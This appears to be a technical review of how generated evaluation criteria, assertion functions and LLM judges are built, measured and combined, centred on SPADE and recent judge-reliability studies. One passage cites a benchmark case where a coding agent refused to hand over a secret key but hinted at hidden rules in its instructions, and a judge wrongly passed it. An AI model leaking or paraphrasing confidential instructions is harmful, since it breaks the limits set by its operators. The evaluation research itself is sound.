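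The closest evidence on criteria is an audit of an agent system in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026). The system had a guard that compared each instruction with a rewritten version and raised an alarm if their cosine similarity fell below 0.60. Frias tried 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, and none triggered the alarm. One replaced "withhold the study drug" with "administer the study drug" and scored 0.96. The similarity scores were worst at separating faithful rewrites from those that changed a quantity or weakened an obligation, for example from "must" to "should". Both kinds of change could easily occur in a list of criteria.

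Some embedding models do better. Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that shared just as many words with the original, and the best two of nine configurations rated the paraphrase higher 79% to 90% of the time, though each condition had only ten pairs. Training can also help. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) describes an embedding model trained to separate paraphrases from negations. None of these studies tested text-embedding-3-large, so its error rate on criteria is unknown.

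Reversals have probably not affected the averages in *PROMPTEVALS* much, since a model given "no more than five" rarely writes "at least five". It is more likely to write "exactly five highlights", which is also wrong but would probably score as an excellent match because the wording is so close to the reference criterion. Such false matches matter most to a developer who uses the score to accept or reject individual criteria.

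### Letting a language model decide what matches

Newer work often has a language model compare the criteria. In *The Coverage Selection Gap*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) scored generated rubrics for legal and financial due diligence against rubrics written by senior professionals. For each reference criterion, they used embeddings to find the six nearest generated criteria, then had GPT-5.6 Sol decide whether any of them expressed the same requirement. A generated criterion that reversed a limit in the reference would still reach this shortlist, but the model could reject it.

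The figures are also easier to interpret. In the financial example, recall would be two out of three, because the list covers two of the three requirements. Duplicates would still carry no penalty, since each one matches a reference criterion and so counts as correct. The method also depends on the model's judgement. Karkehabadi and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol both to write the criteria and to match them, and no one independently checked the matches.

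The definition of a match can change the score more than the choice of model does. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (Skalnes, Price and colleagues, 2026) compared rubrics written by three recent models for 105 HealthBench questions with the physicians' rubrics. F1 was around 0.5 under a loose definition of similarity and as low as 0.1 when one criterion had to logically entail the other. Under the loose definition, the three models differed by at most 0.04. Even under entailment, "exactly five highlights" would match "no more than five", because any summary that meets the first also meets the second.

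Skalnes and colleagues propose testing instead whether meeting the generated criteria improves an answer. They have a model edit an answer as little as possible until it passes every generated criterion, then count how many more of the physicians' criteria it meets. Answers edited to meet criteria from Qwen3.8-27B, a small open-weight model, showed no significant gain. Answers edited to meet criteria from Opus 5, a frontier model, met 11% of the physicians' criteria they had previously failed. The two models' F1 scores differed by only 0.02, so the similarity measure barely reflected this difference.

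Editing answers to fail the generated criteria had a much larger effect. The edited answers failed 55% to 70% of the physicians' criteria that the originals had met. This is encouraging for assertions, which are meant to catch bad outputs. But the edits also cut the answers to 42% of their original length on average, and an answer that has lost more than half its text will fail many criteria on almost any list.

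## Turning written criteria into checks that run

A developer with a good list of criteria still needs a program that applies them to each output. A model can write that program too, but it can turn a sound criterion into a bad check. Many of these checks also call an LLM judge, which makes mistakes of its own.

### From a criterion to a function

After GPT-4 lists criteria in plain language, SPADE prompts it again to write Python functions that check whether a response meets them. Each function receives the response, the prompt and the data for that run. It can use external Python libraries and send a yes-or-no question to an LLM judge.

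Shankar and colleagues show two functions for version 5 of the film template, in which the developer asked for the genre and any cast shared with films the user has watched. One function looks up the genre in the data and returns true if the response contains it. The other sends the response to a judge, which checks whether it mentions shared cast members and whether it gets them right, and returns true only if both checks pass.

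Both functions could fail unnoticed. If the data has no field called `movie_genre`, the first one searches for an empty string, which Python finds in every text, so every response passes. The template's placeholder for film details is `movie_info`, so the genre may well have another name in the data. The second function requires a mention of shared cast even when the film shares no actors with those in the user's history, so it would probably flag a correct note.

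When a criterion is vague, the second prompt allows GPT-4 to write several functions for it. For "concise", one function might allow three sentences, another might allow 25 words, and a third might ask a judge whether the response is concise. These are guesses at what the developer meant, and they can conflict with the template. A 60-word film note meets the template's 100-word limit but fails the 25-word check. If all three functions run together, the strictest one determines the result, so the developer has to choose among them, usually with the help of labelled outputs. EvalGen also writes several versions of each check and has to choose between them.

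### What the early deployment can show

SPADE's online prototype produced one to ten assertions per run, with an average of 3.3. Users clicked the download button in 48 of more than 2,000 runs, or about 2%. Nobody clicked the "thumbs down" button, and one LangChain user posted an enthusiastic review.

These figures show interest but hardly anything about quality. The download count is a minimum, because users could also copy the code from the screen, which the team didn't measure. It also doesn't show whether anyone ran the code. People who dislike a free demo often close it without complaining, so the lack of complaints is weak evidence too, and Shankar and colleagues don't treat it as proof that the assertions were good. The figure of over 2,000 pipelines in their abstract is a count of runs, and one person may have run the same prompt several times.

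Better evidence that SPADE's assertions are useful comes from a startup that suggests outfits, which put them into production to check tens of thousands of outputs a day. This is only one company, but it bears the consequences if the assertions are wrong.

### Faults in the generated functions

Many of the chat prompts in the deployment included an instruction to avoid anything unrelated to the user's question. For criteria such as "avoid unrelated ideas", GPT-4 wrote poor checks that searched the response for the word "unrelated" or for an apology about finding nothing related. Off-topic responses rarely contain either, so they would pass, while an honest apology would fail.

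GPT-4 did better with another kind of exclusion. Some developers told their model to query a particular database but not to name it in the answer, and the checks GPT-4 wrote enforced this accurately. A text search works there because it only has to find a specific name. Deciding whether an idea is unrelated requires a judge that reads both the question and the answer.

Other functions crashed. In its experiments, SPADE counted a crash as a failed output. This is reasonable if the function crashes because the output isn't valid JSON, but not if it crashes because it looks for a field that the input data never had. It would be better for a developer to record crashes separately.

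Some functions worked but set conditions that no output met, such as an exact phrase that the model never used. When Shankar and colleagues kept every generated function for nine pipelines, at least one function in each set failed every output, so coverage and the false failure rate were both 100%.

The results for individual functions give a rough idea of how often this step goes wrong. GPT-4 wrote 416 functions for the nine pipelines, and the team tested them on about 75 labelled outputs per pipeline. Of the functions, 181 (44%) wrongly flagged more than a quarter of the good outputs. The share ranged from 21% for a pipeline that summarised earnings calls to 60% for one that wrote negotiation strategies.

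Some of these failures may come from functions that correctly implemented a wrong or outdated criterion, and the paper doesn't separate them from failures caused by bad code. The figure also leaves out functions that pass everything, like the genre check with a missing field, because they never flag a good output. Current models write much better code than GPT-4 did in early 2024, so crashes have probably become less common. It is still worth running each new check on a few real outputs and on at least one that should fail.

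### Code, a judge or both

The three requirements of the financial template call for different kinds of check:

| Criterion | Suitable check | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No more than five highlights | Code that counts list items | The model formats the list in an unexpected way |
| Professional, neutral tone | A judge, with a definition of the tone | The judge applies a stricter or looser standard |
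| Uses only information in the table | Code for the figures, then a judge that sees the table | The judge accepts a claim that is only partly supported |

Code is the better choice for checking anything countable, even when a judge could do it. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested 12 judges on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can verify, such as using no commas. The judges agreed with the program on 81% to 91% of the criteria, and GPT-5 was among the best at about 91%. Newer models probably count better, but they have no advantage over a few lines of code for these checks. The developer can make the code more reliable by having the template specify a list format.

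The table criterion benefits from combining code with a judge. Code can extract every number in the summary and look for it in the table. If a number is missing, the code sends it to the judge with its sentence and the table, and the judge decides whether the number follows from the data. The judge also checks separately whether any sentence gets the direction of a change wrong.

If the judge answered correctly, the mixed check would fix both of the number check's errors in the earlier ten-summary example. Coverage of the whole set would rise from 75% to 100%, and the false failure rate would fall from 33% to 17%.

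### How often judges apply a criterion correctly

In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) measured how well model judges apply written criteria. Their test has 2,458 items, each with an output, a single criterion and a human decision on whether the output meets it. The outputs are either research reports, which average about 7,000 tokens, or full records of coding agents at work, which average about 49,000. Two groups of annotators labelled all the items independently and agreed on 90.4% of them. The researchers settled the rest by rechecking the evidence.

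The scores below are balanced accuracy, the average of the share of met criteria that the judge marks as met and the share of unmet criteria that it marks as unmet. Guessing would score 50%.

| Judge | Research reports | Coding records |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1% | 71.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6% | 61.7% |
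| Human annotators, on average | 94.5% | 90.5% |

The best judges scored nearly as well as the human annotators, whose scores are slightly inflated because the final labels came largely from their work. Small models varied widely. On the research reports, Qwen3.5-9B was only a few points behind the best judges, while Llama 3.1 8B did little better than guessing.

A check that scores 95% can still flag mostly good outputs when it runs on every output and few are bad. Suppose a judge is right 95% of the time on both good and bad outputs, and one output in a hundred breaks the criterion. In 10,000 outputs, the judge catches 95 of the 100 bad ones but also flags 495 good ones, so about five out of six flagged outputs are good. With ten such checks whose errors are independent, at least one of them would wrongly flag about 40% of good outputs.

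A short financial summary should be easier to judge than a long report, so the error rate may be lower in practice. But the criteria in the test were unusually clean, because people wrote them and Peng and colleagues removed about 6% as ambiguous or impossible to verify. Judges would probably make more errors with a generated list that nobody has reviewed.

The researchers found two common types of mistake. Sometimes a judge accepted partial evidence as if it met the whole criterion. In one case, a user asked a coding agent for a secret key, and the agent refused but referred to a hidden rule in its instructions. The criterion prohibited quoting or paraphrasing those instructions, but the judge passed the response because it revealed no secrets, which was a different requirement. In other cases, judges added their own requirements, such as particular wording.

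GPT-5.4 tended to be too strict with the coding records, while Gemini and Claude tended to overlook missing steps. The three models mostly made different mistakes. Their errors overlapped by an average of only 16% on research reports and 21% on coding records, so a second judge from another company could catch many of the first one's errors. Asking the same judge several times and taking the majority verdict also helped, but most of the gain came within three to five votes, because repetition can't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time.

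A stricter judge prompt raised Qwen3.5-27B's score on the coding records by 11.8 points but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. The comparison used only a fifth of the data, about 170 coding items, so small differences mean little, but these two are large enough to suggest that developers should retest their instructions when they switch judges.

### Verdicts that change with the wording

A judge may also change its verdict when someone rewords a criterion without changing its meaning. To measure this, researchers have to allow for how much the judge's verdicts vary when the wording stays the same. In a test by Tkachenko and colleagues, GPT-5 mini had 97.2% agreement on criteria across eight runs, but other judges vary more.

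Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, studied judges that read a written safety policy and decide whether an agent acted safely. A model rewrote the policy by changing its sentence structure, replacing words with synonyms, or moving exceptions to the front. Three annotators had to agree that each rewrite kept the policy's meaning. The researchers then took the rate at which verdicts changed after a rewrite and subtracted the rate at which they changed when the original prompt was run again.

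| Judge | Changed on a rerun | Extra changes, all three rewrites (points) | Extra changes, moved exceptions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.8% | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6 | 6.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5 | 9.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6 | 6.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8 | −0.8 |

Moving exceptions had the largest effect on three of the four smaller models. Rewording had no measurable effect beyond normal variation on GPT-5.6 Sol, the only frontier model tested.

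Weng and colleagues' results don't support their conclusion that harmless rewrites affect judges about as much as real changes in policy. When they replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, 32% to 71% of verdicts changed, almost all from unsafe to safe. No type of harmless rewrite added more than 10.4 points to the share of verdicts that changed for any judge. Ordinary inconsistency is also the likelier explanation for the 31% of GPT-5.6 Sol's changes that they call unreasonable because the cases were clear and the rewrite was equivalent. That judge's verdicts change just as often when the policy stays the same.

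Hisada and colleagues found an effect of similar size on individual criteria, which are much shorter than a safety policy. They graded the same medical answers with two versions of a rubric. Verdicts differed on 7.3% of the criteria whose text was identical and on 10.7% of those that a model had translated again, so new wording added about three percentage points. *JudgeSense* (2026), which also allows for ordinary inconsistency, found that rewording the judge's prompt mattered most when the judge had to give a rating instead of making a choice. This gives developers another reason to ask true-or-false questions.

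*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of criteria for 1,000 HealthBench conversations, and the verdict changed in only 16.8% of the pairs with Gemma and 32.2% of those with LLaMA. Whether a verdict should change depends on how the reversal is worded. If "recommends seeing a doctor" becomes "advises against seeing a doctor", an answer that mentions no doctor fails both, so its verdict should stay the same. The paper nevertheless assumes that every verdict should change. Some of the reversed criteria may also have been faulty, because Mistral 7B, a small model, wrote them. The results therefore probably overstate how often judges miss a reversal, but the rates of change are low enough to justify testing a judge on outputs that clearly break the criterion.

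Rewording a criterion matters most when a developer compares results over time. If someone tidies up the tone criterion on Monday, a rise of two or three percentage points in the failure rate on Tuesday may come from the new wording rather than a change in the outputs.

### Judges that favour their own outputs

Developers often use the same model to write outputs and to judge them. Pombal and colleagues tested whether this makes a judge too lenient. For each judge, they calculated

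self-preference ratio = (share of its own failures that it wrongly passes) / (average share of unrelated models' failures that it wrongly passes)

Here a failure is a criterion that an output doesn't meet. If a judge wrongly passes 6% of its own failures and 4% of unrelated models' failures, the ratio is 1.5. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

Besides IFEval, the researchers used LiveCodeBench and HealthBench. The criteria for LiveCodeBench were 5,685 unit tests for 177 programming problems. Programs supplied the correct verdicts for IFEval and LiveCodeBench. HealthBench has no answer key, so they treated the majority vote of five judges from different model families as correct.

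| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |

GPT-5's very high ratio of 20 comes from a small number of mistakes, which were concentrated on its own programs. It was the most accurate judge on LiveCodeBench, with 97% of its verdicts correct. On IFEval, the uncertainty around its ratio runs from 0.48 to 2.53, so that result shows very little.

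One explanation is that GPT-5 fails only on hard problems, where any judge would struggle. When the researchers compared programs of similar difficulty, the ratio fell but stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups. But they measured difficulty by how well all 12 judges did, so a simpler explanation is still possible. A model that misunderstands a problem while solving it may misunderstand it the same way while judging the solution. Either way, it is a poor choice for finding its own mistakes.

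Self-preference can be large enough to change a ranking. On HealthBench, after allowing for each judge's general leniency, GPT-5 gave itself more than four extra points out of 100, and Gemma 3 4B gave itself almost 11. The bias was stronger for criteria about communication than about accuracy, so the tone check in the financial pipeline is a good candidate for a judge from a different model family. On IFEval, a majority vote among judges from five families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it.

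### Several criteria in one call

Checking ten criteria separately on 100,000 outputs takes a million calls to a judge. Putting all ten in one request reduces this to 100,000, but the criteria can then affect one another's verdicts.

*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compares the two methods on medical answers with up to ten criteria each. Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict with both methods on 88.7% of the criteria, but only 36% of the answers got the same verdict on every criterion. The second figure follows largely from the first, because if each of ten verdicts has an 88.7% chance of staying the same, all ten will stay the same about 30% of the time. Random variation explains little of the disagreement between the methods, since repeated runs agreed on at least 98% of verdicts.

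*Multi-Crit* (2025), a study of judges that compare answers about images, offers a likely reason. When a model writes all its verdicts in one reply, the earlier ones can influence the later ones, so it tends to favour the same answer throughout. A poor verdict on a summary's tone could affect the verdict on its figures in the same way.

The Qwen3 comparison uses the separate verdicts as the standard without checking them against human labels, so it shows that verdicts change, but not that they get worse. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) measured accuracy directly, with three LLM judges on chemistry answers and HealthBench. Judging the whole rubric at once changed accuracy by between −0.9 and +2.2 points, and chance could explain each difference.

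Checking several criteria in one call seems to be riskier for longer outputs. Peng and colleagues found small, mixed effects on research reports, but on the much longer coding records, every judge they tested lost accuracy once a call contained four or five criteria, often by more than ten points. A short financial summary is closer to the research reports, so its tone and table questions could probably share a call. Testing separate and combined calls on a few dozen labelled summaries would show whether combining the questions reduces accuracy.

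## Choosing a small set of checks with labelled outputs

An output has to pass every check in a set, so false failures accumulate as the set grows. Suppose a developer has 20 checks, each of which wrongly flags 2% of good outputs. If their mistakes are independent, the probability that a good output passes all 20 is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. The set therefore rejects about a third of good outputs, although each check looks accurate on its own.

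The mistakes may not be independent, but Shankar and colleagues give bounds in the SPADE paper that hold either way. For a set S and a new check f,

max(FFR(S), FFR(f)) ≤ FFR(S ∪ {f}) ≤ FFR(S) + FFR(f)

If each of the 20 checks wrongly flags 2% of good outputs, the set's false failure rate can range from 2%, when they all flag the same outputs, to 40%, when no two flag the same one.

Removing checks lowers the rate at which good outputs are rejected, but may let bad ones through. SPADE often writes more than 50 candidate checks from a handful of prompt edits. That is too many to compare every combination by hand, so it chooses a set automatically, using outputs that a person has labelled good or bad.

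### The choice as an integer program

SPADE looks for the smallest set of checks that catches at least a fraction α of the bad labelled outputs and wrongly flags at most a fraction τ of the good ones. Shankar and colleagues write this as an integer program, a problem of minimising a quantity subject to linear conditions on whole-number variables. Standard software can solve such programs.

Let aᵢⱼ be 1 if check j flags output i, and 0 if it doesn't. The program chooses three kinds of variable, each 0 or 1:

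- xⱼ is 1 if the set includes check j.
- uᵢ is 1 if the program counts bad output i as caught.
- zᵢ is 1 if the program counts good output i as a false failure.

In slightly shorter notation than the paper's, the program is to minimise Σⱼ xⱼ subject to

uᵢ ≤ Σⱼ aᵢⱼxⱼ for every bad output i

zᵢ ≥ aᵢⱼxⱼ for every good output i and every check j

Σᵢ uᵢ ≥ α × (number of bad outputs)

Σᵢ zᵢ ≤ τ × (number of good outputs)

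The condition on uᵢ lets a bad output count as caught only if a selected check flags it. The condition on zᵢ makes a good output count as one false failure if any selected check flags it, no matter how many do.

The ten financial summaries from earlier make a small example. Numbers 1 to 6 are good, and 7 to 10 are bad. Suppose there are now five candidate checks:

| Candidate check | Bad summaries it flags | Good summaries it flags |
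|---|---|---|
| No more than five highlights (code) | 7, 8 | – |
| Professional, neutral tone (judge) | 8 | 5 |
| Every figure appears in the table (code) | 9 | 3 |
| Every statement agrees with the table (judge) | 9, 10 | 6 |
| No advice to buy or sell shares (judge) | – | – |

Let α be 75% and τ be 20%, so the set must catch at least three of the four bad summaries and may wrongly flag at most one of the six good ones. No single check catches more than two bad summaries, so the set needs at least two checks. Only three of the ten possible pairs catch enough:

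- The highlights check and the figures check catch 7, 8 and 9, and wrongly flag 3.
- The highlights check and the table judge catch all four, and wrongly flag 6.
- The tone judge and the table judge catch 8, 9 and 10, but wrongly flag both 5 and 6, which breaks the ceiling.

The program minimises only the number of checks, so the two pairs that include the highlights check are equally good solutions, even though only one of them catches all four bad summaries. To select that pair, the developer could raise α to 100% or break the tie with the alignment score that Shankar and colleagues define in the EvalGen paper, which is the harmonic mean of coverage and 1 − FFR. The pair with the figures check scores 0.79 and the pair with the table judge scores 0.91.

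A simpler method would test each check separately and keep those with a false failure rate below the ceiling. It would keep all five, because none wrongly flags more than one good summary. Together, though, they wrongly flag summaries 3, 5 and 6, half of the good ones.

### Why the problem is hard in general

Each extra candidate doubles the number of possible sets. Five candidates give 32 sets, and the 106 candidates for one of SPADE's test pipelines give about 8 × 10³¹.

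Shankar and colleagues show that finding the smallest acceptable set of checks is NP-hard, so there is probably no method that is fast on every large case. Their argument uses set cover, the NP-hard problem of finding the fewest groups that together contain every item on a list. Any set cover problem can be turned into a problem of choosing checks by treating each item as a bad output and each group as a check that flags exactly the outputs in that group. With α at 100% and τ at zero, the smallest acceptable set of checks is then the smallest cover. A fast method for choosing checks would therefore also solve set cover quickly, and nobody has found a method that does.

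NP-hardness describes the worst case, and a developer's problem is usually small. The solver's average time never exceeded 1.2 seconds in tests, most of which had tens of candidate checks and fewer than 100 labelled outputs.

### Checks that the labelled outputs never exercise

The program will never select the check for investment advice, because it catches nothing in the ten summaries. But a summary that tells clients to buy shares could do more harm than one with seven highlights. Shankar and colleagues give a similar example for the film pipeline, where the program would discard a correct check for a 200-word limit if every labelled note was shorter.

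SPADE uses subsumption to protect such checks. One check subsumes another if every output that fails the second also fails the first. For example, a check that the output is a JSON list with at least two items subsumes a check that it is a JSON list, so the developer can drop the simpler check without missing any bad outputs. None of the other financial checks subsumes the one for investment advice, so dropping it could let a bad output through, even though this isn't apparent from the labels.

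The direction of subsumption is easy to get wrong. The published version of the SPADE paper by Shankar and colleagues describes three checks for gratitude in a code review. The first looks for "thank you", the second also accepts "thanks", and the third accepts "grateful" as well. The paper states that the third check subsumes the others. But if a review has to express gratitude, a review that has "thanks" but neither of the other terms fails the first check and passes the third. The first check is the strictest, so it subsumes the other two. The paper's claim would be right only if the checks forbade these words.

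The revised program keeps the limits on coverage and false failures but minimises a different total:

(checks selected) + (checks left out that no selected check subsumes)

Every check adds one to this total unless the program leaves it out and a selected check subsumes it. The investment advice check adds one whether or not the program selects it, so the new objective allows the check but doesn't require it. A developer who wants to keep such checks whenever the ceiling allows could add slightly more to the total for leaving one out than for selecting it, for example 1.01 instead of 1.

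Without labelled outputs, the problem becomes easy. The developer can keep only the checks that no other check subsumes. This removes duplicates, but the developer can't tell which of the remaining checks reject good outputs.

SPADE uses GPT-4 to find pairs of checks in which one subsumes the other, because many checks call a judge and can't be compared by analysing code alone. It first prompts GPT-4 for as many pairs as possible, then prompts it again to convert the answer into a machine-readable list. SPADE then discards any pair that the labelled outputs contradict.

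Two of the researchers reviewed the pairs and found that 82% were correct on average, from 68% for a pipeline that writes negotiation strategies to 90% for one that reviews code. They didn't measure how many pairs GPT-4 missed, since that could mean labelling tens of thousands of pairs per pipeline. A missed pair only leaves a duplicate in the set, such as the code review pipeline's two checks for whether the review suggests improvements. A wrong pair can do more damage by removing a check that catches something no other check does.

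### The test on nine pipelines

Shankar and colleagues tested SPADE on nine pipelines with about 75 labelled outputs each. They required every set of checks to catch at least 60% of the bad outputs and flag at most 25% of the good ones. Using all the candidate checks together flagged every output, so they compared SPADE with simply testing each check separately against the 25% limit.

The averages below come from the results for the individual pipelines.

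| | Checks tested separately | SPADE, coverage only | SPADE, with subsumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks kept, out of 416 | 235 | 18 | 168 |
| Average share of checks kept | 55.6% | 5.5% | 42.0% |
| Average false failure rate | 31.6% | 12.2% | 10.3% |
| Average coverage | 99.7% | 75.1% | 92.7% |
| Pipelines above the 25% ceiling | 4 | 0 | 0 |

In four pipelines, checks that had been tested separately exceeded the ceiling on flagged good outputs when they were combined. The worst case was the pipeline that suggests outfits, where 67 checks each stayed within the ceiling but together flagged 88% of the good outputs. In the other three pipelines, the combined checks flagged between 44% and 67%.

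The abstract reports that SPADE reduces the number of checks by 14% and false failures by 21%. These are differences in percentage points. The average share of checks kept fell from 55.6% to 42.0%, and the average false failure rate fell from 31.6% to 10.3%. In relative terms, SPADE kept about a quarter fewer checks and cut false failures by two thirds, so the abstract understates the improvement. It also omits the drawback, a seven-point drop in average coverage.

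Most of that loss came from the outfit pipeline, where coverage fell from 97% to 62%, and the set still flagged 22% of the good outputs. This was the most realistic of the nine tests, because only this pipeline's labels came from its own developer, and it had the worst result. The reason may instead be that it had by far the most candidate checks, but one pipeline isn't enough to tell.

The version without subsumption kept very few checks. For a pipeline that writes welcome emails to new customers, it kept one, which searches for five phrases such as "reach out" and "if you have any questions". This check separated all 55 bad emails from all 43 good ones. But it would reject a good email that ended with "just reply to this message", and it would pass an email that got the product's name wrong. Because the program minimizes only the number of checks, it also allows avoidable false failures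 up to the ceiling. For the workout pipeline, the version without subsumption chose two checks that flagged 21% of the good outputs, although the version with subsumption found eight that flagged none.

According to the paper, the version with subsumption left out a check that met the ceiling on its own only if the chosen set subsumed it. This can't be true for six of the nine pipelines. Removing a subsumed check changes neither coverage nor the false failure rate, because every output it flags still fails the set. But in all six, at least one of these rates differs from the result of testing checks separately, so SPADE must have dropped checks that flagged outputs nothing else in the set flagged. The most likely explanation is that GPT-4 wrongly judged some checks to be subsumed, though SPADE's comparison with the labelled outputs should have removed those errors. Either way, false failures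 fell because SPADE enforced the ceiling on the whole set, not because it removed duplicates.

### What 75 labelled outputs can show

Shankar and colleagues measured both rates on the same outputs they used to choose the checks, which makes the results look better than they would on new outputs. Suppose a check would wrongly fail 10% of all good outputs. The workout pipeline has only 19 good outputs, and the chance that this check flags none of them is 0.9¹⁹, or 13.5%. Among 20 such checks, two or three would flag none of the 19 by luck, and the selection step would favour them.

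A result of zero false failures also leaves considerable uncertainty about the true rate. SPADE's set for a pipeline that writes Twitter threads flagged none of the 50 good outputs. If the set wrongly fails a fraction p of good outputs, the chance of this result is (1 − p)⁵⁰, which is 5% when p is 5.8%. The data are therefore compatible with a true rate of nearly 6%. This upper limit is approximately 3/n, where n is the number of good outputs. For the workout pipeline, the exact limit is 15%.

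These limits assume the developer chose the set before seeing the labels. If the developer used the same labels to choose the set, the true rate could be even higher. To show that a set wrongly flags less than 2% of good outputs, a developer needs to test it on about 150 new good outputs and find that it flags none of them.

Coverage is even less certain because it is measured only on the bad outputs. SPADE's set for code reviews caught 14 of 16 bad outputs, or 87.5%, but the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 62% to 98%. Bad outputs are also hard to collect from a pipeline that works well. Nearly half of the outputs in these tests were bad, but if a pipeline fails once in a hundred runs, a developer would have to label about 3,500 random outputs to find 35 failures.

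ChatGPT wrote the example inputs for six of the nine pipelines, and the researchers reviewed them. The researchers then labelled the outputs of eight pipelines by whether they followed the prompt's instructions. Since the checks come from versions of the same prompt, this labelling favours checks that restate the prompt. It can't show whether the set would catch a failure that the developer never thought to forbid.

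The obvious remedy is to choose the checks on some of the labelled outputs and test them on the rest. Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, go further and divide the labels into three blocks, which they use to propose panels of judges, fit a rule for combining the verdicts, and pick a winner. By a standard statistical argument, the possible error from picking a winner grows roughly as

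√(log |C| / n)

where |C| is the number of candidates and n is the number of labels used to compare them. With the 76 labelled code reviews, this comes to 0.17 for ten candidate sets. For all 2⁴⁴ subsets of that pipeline's 44 checks it is 0.63, on a scale where the largest possible error is 1. These figures are worst-case and approximate, but they are a good reason to shortlist a few sets using half of the labels and compare only those on the other half.

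### Other ways to choose or combine checks

*Auto-Validate by-History* (2023) addressed a very similar problem for conventional data pipelines before SPADE. It chooses checks on columns of data, such as a limit on missing values, and raises an alert if any check fails. It reverses SPADE's objective by setting a limit on false alarms and catching as many faults as possible within that limit. Its example limit is 0.1%, far stricter than SPADE's 25%, because even rare false alarms take up engineers' time when thousands of pipelines run regularly.

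The tool adds up the checks' false alarm rates, which gives an upper limit on their combined rate whether or not their mistakes overlap. It then repeatedly picks the check that catches the most new faults relative to its false alarm rate. The resulting set always catches at least 32% as many faults as the best possible set.

Adding up the rates requires many labelled outputs if a developer has to estimate each rate from them. To keep the total for 20 checks below 5%, each check may wrongly flag only 0.25% of good outputs. Showing that for a single check takes about 1,200 good outputs with no false failures. Showing that the whole set stays below 5% takes only about 60 such outputs, provided that none of them was used to choose the set.

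*Auto-Validate by-History* also offers a way around the shortage of bad examples. It damages good data in 60 ways, for instance by introducing missing values or changing units, then records which checks detect the damage. A developer could do the same with a good financial summary by adding a sixth highlight, changing a digit or inserting a sentence that recommends the shares. That last change would finally test the check for investment advice. Planted faults show whether a check works, but not how often the fault occurs in practice.

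Another option is to reject an output only if it fails at least two checks. With 20 independent checks that each wrongly flag 2% of good outputs, this lowers the set's false failure rate from 33% to 6%. However, an output whose only fault is having seven highlights would pass. The rule works better for several checks that look for the same problem, such as three judges assessing tone, than for a list of separate requirements.

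*AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses labels to weight each measure. The system writes 17 measures for a task by default, all scored by LLM judges, and can add others from a bank of 48 existing ones. A regression against human ratings then selects five and combines them into one score. On three larger datasets, performance levelled off after about 80 ratings.

Unlike the SPADE results, these come from outputs kept aside for testing. With Qwen3 32B as the judge, the combined score had a rank correlation of 0.38 with people's good-or-bad verdicts on product descriptions, compared with 0.27 for a single judge prompt. A correlation of 0.38 is still a weak basis for rejecting individual outputs. On travel plans, with only 37 ratings to learn from and GPT-4o mini as the judge, the correlation was −0.03. Ryan and colleagues warn that with so few labels a measure may match the ratings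 by coincidence.

Their regression doesn't remove duplicates either. In the form they describe, it weights each measure by how closely its scores vary with the ratings, so two versions of the same measure get nearly equal weights and both can end up in the final five. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) deals with repetition by choosing criteria whose embeddings point in different directions. This takes less computation than testing whether one criterion subsumes another, but you can't tell from similar embeddings which of two criteria is stricter.

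In *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, Li (2026) questions whether weak judges should be dropped at all. Li used 38 to 174 judges to decide which of two answers was better, with half of the labelled pairs for fitting and half for testing. Li then calibrated the combined verdict, adjusting its probabilities to match how often it was right. On all four benchmarks, keeping every judge gave better probabilities after calibration than keeping only the five most accurate.

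A weighted vote can use a judge that is usually wrong by reversing its verdict, so a judge that is right 30% of the time is as informative as one that is right 70% of the time. A set of assertions can't reverse a check's verdict, so a check that is usually wrong rejects good outputs. Li also found that dropping weak judges could improve accuracy when there was no calibration. Running dozens of judges on every live output would also be expensive.

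Adding similar judges to a set that an output must pass helps less if the judges tend to make the same mistakes. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) analyses a series of judges that all answer the same question. In one calculation, half of the answers are wrong at the start and each judge catches 70% of the errors. If the judges' mistakes were independent, 99.8% of the answers that passed five judges would be right. With a moderate correlation of 0.3, only 95.3% would be, because the errors that get past the first few judges are mostly ones that the other judges miss too. These results are theoretical and were checked on synthetic data. They suggest replacing a repeated judge with one that uses a different model family or a different source of evidence.

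Labels can also correct the failure rate that a finished set reports. If the set flags a share p of live outputs, has coverage c and has a false failure rate f, the share of outputs that are really bad is

θ = (p − f) / (c − f)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes this kind of correction for a single judge, using a small set of human labels to estimate the judge's error rates. Suppose a set with 75% coverage flags 12% of outputs. If f is 10%, 3% of the outputs are bad, but if f is 6%, almost 9% are. Fifty good outputs are too few to distinguish these two values of f reliably. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) addresses the same problem by combining a small set of human labels with a much larger set of judge verdicts. Shankar and colleagues had suggested a similar combination as future work for SPADE.

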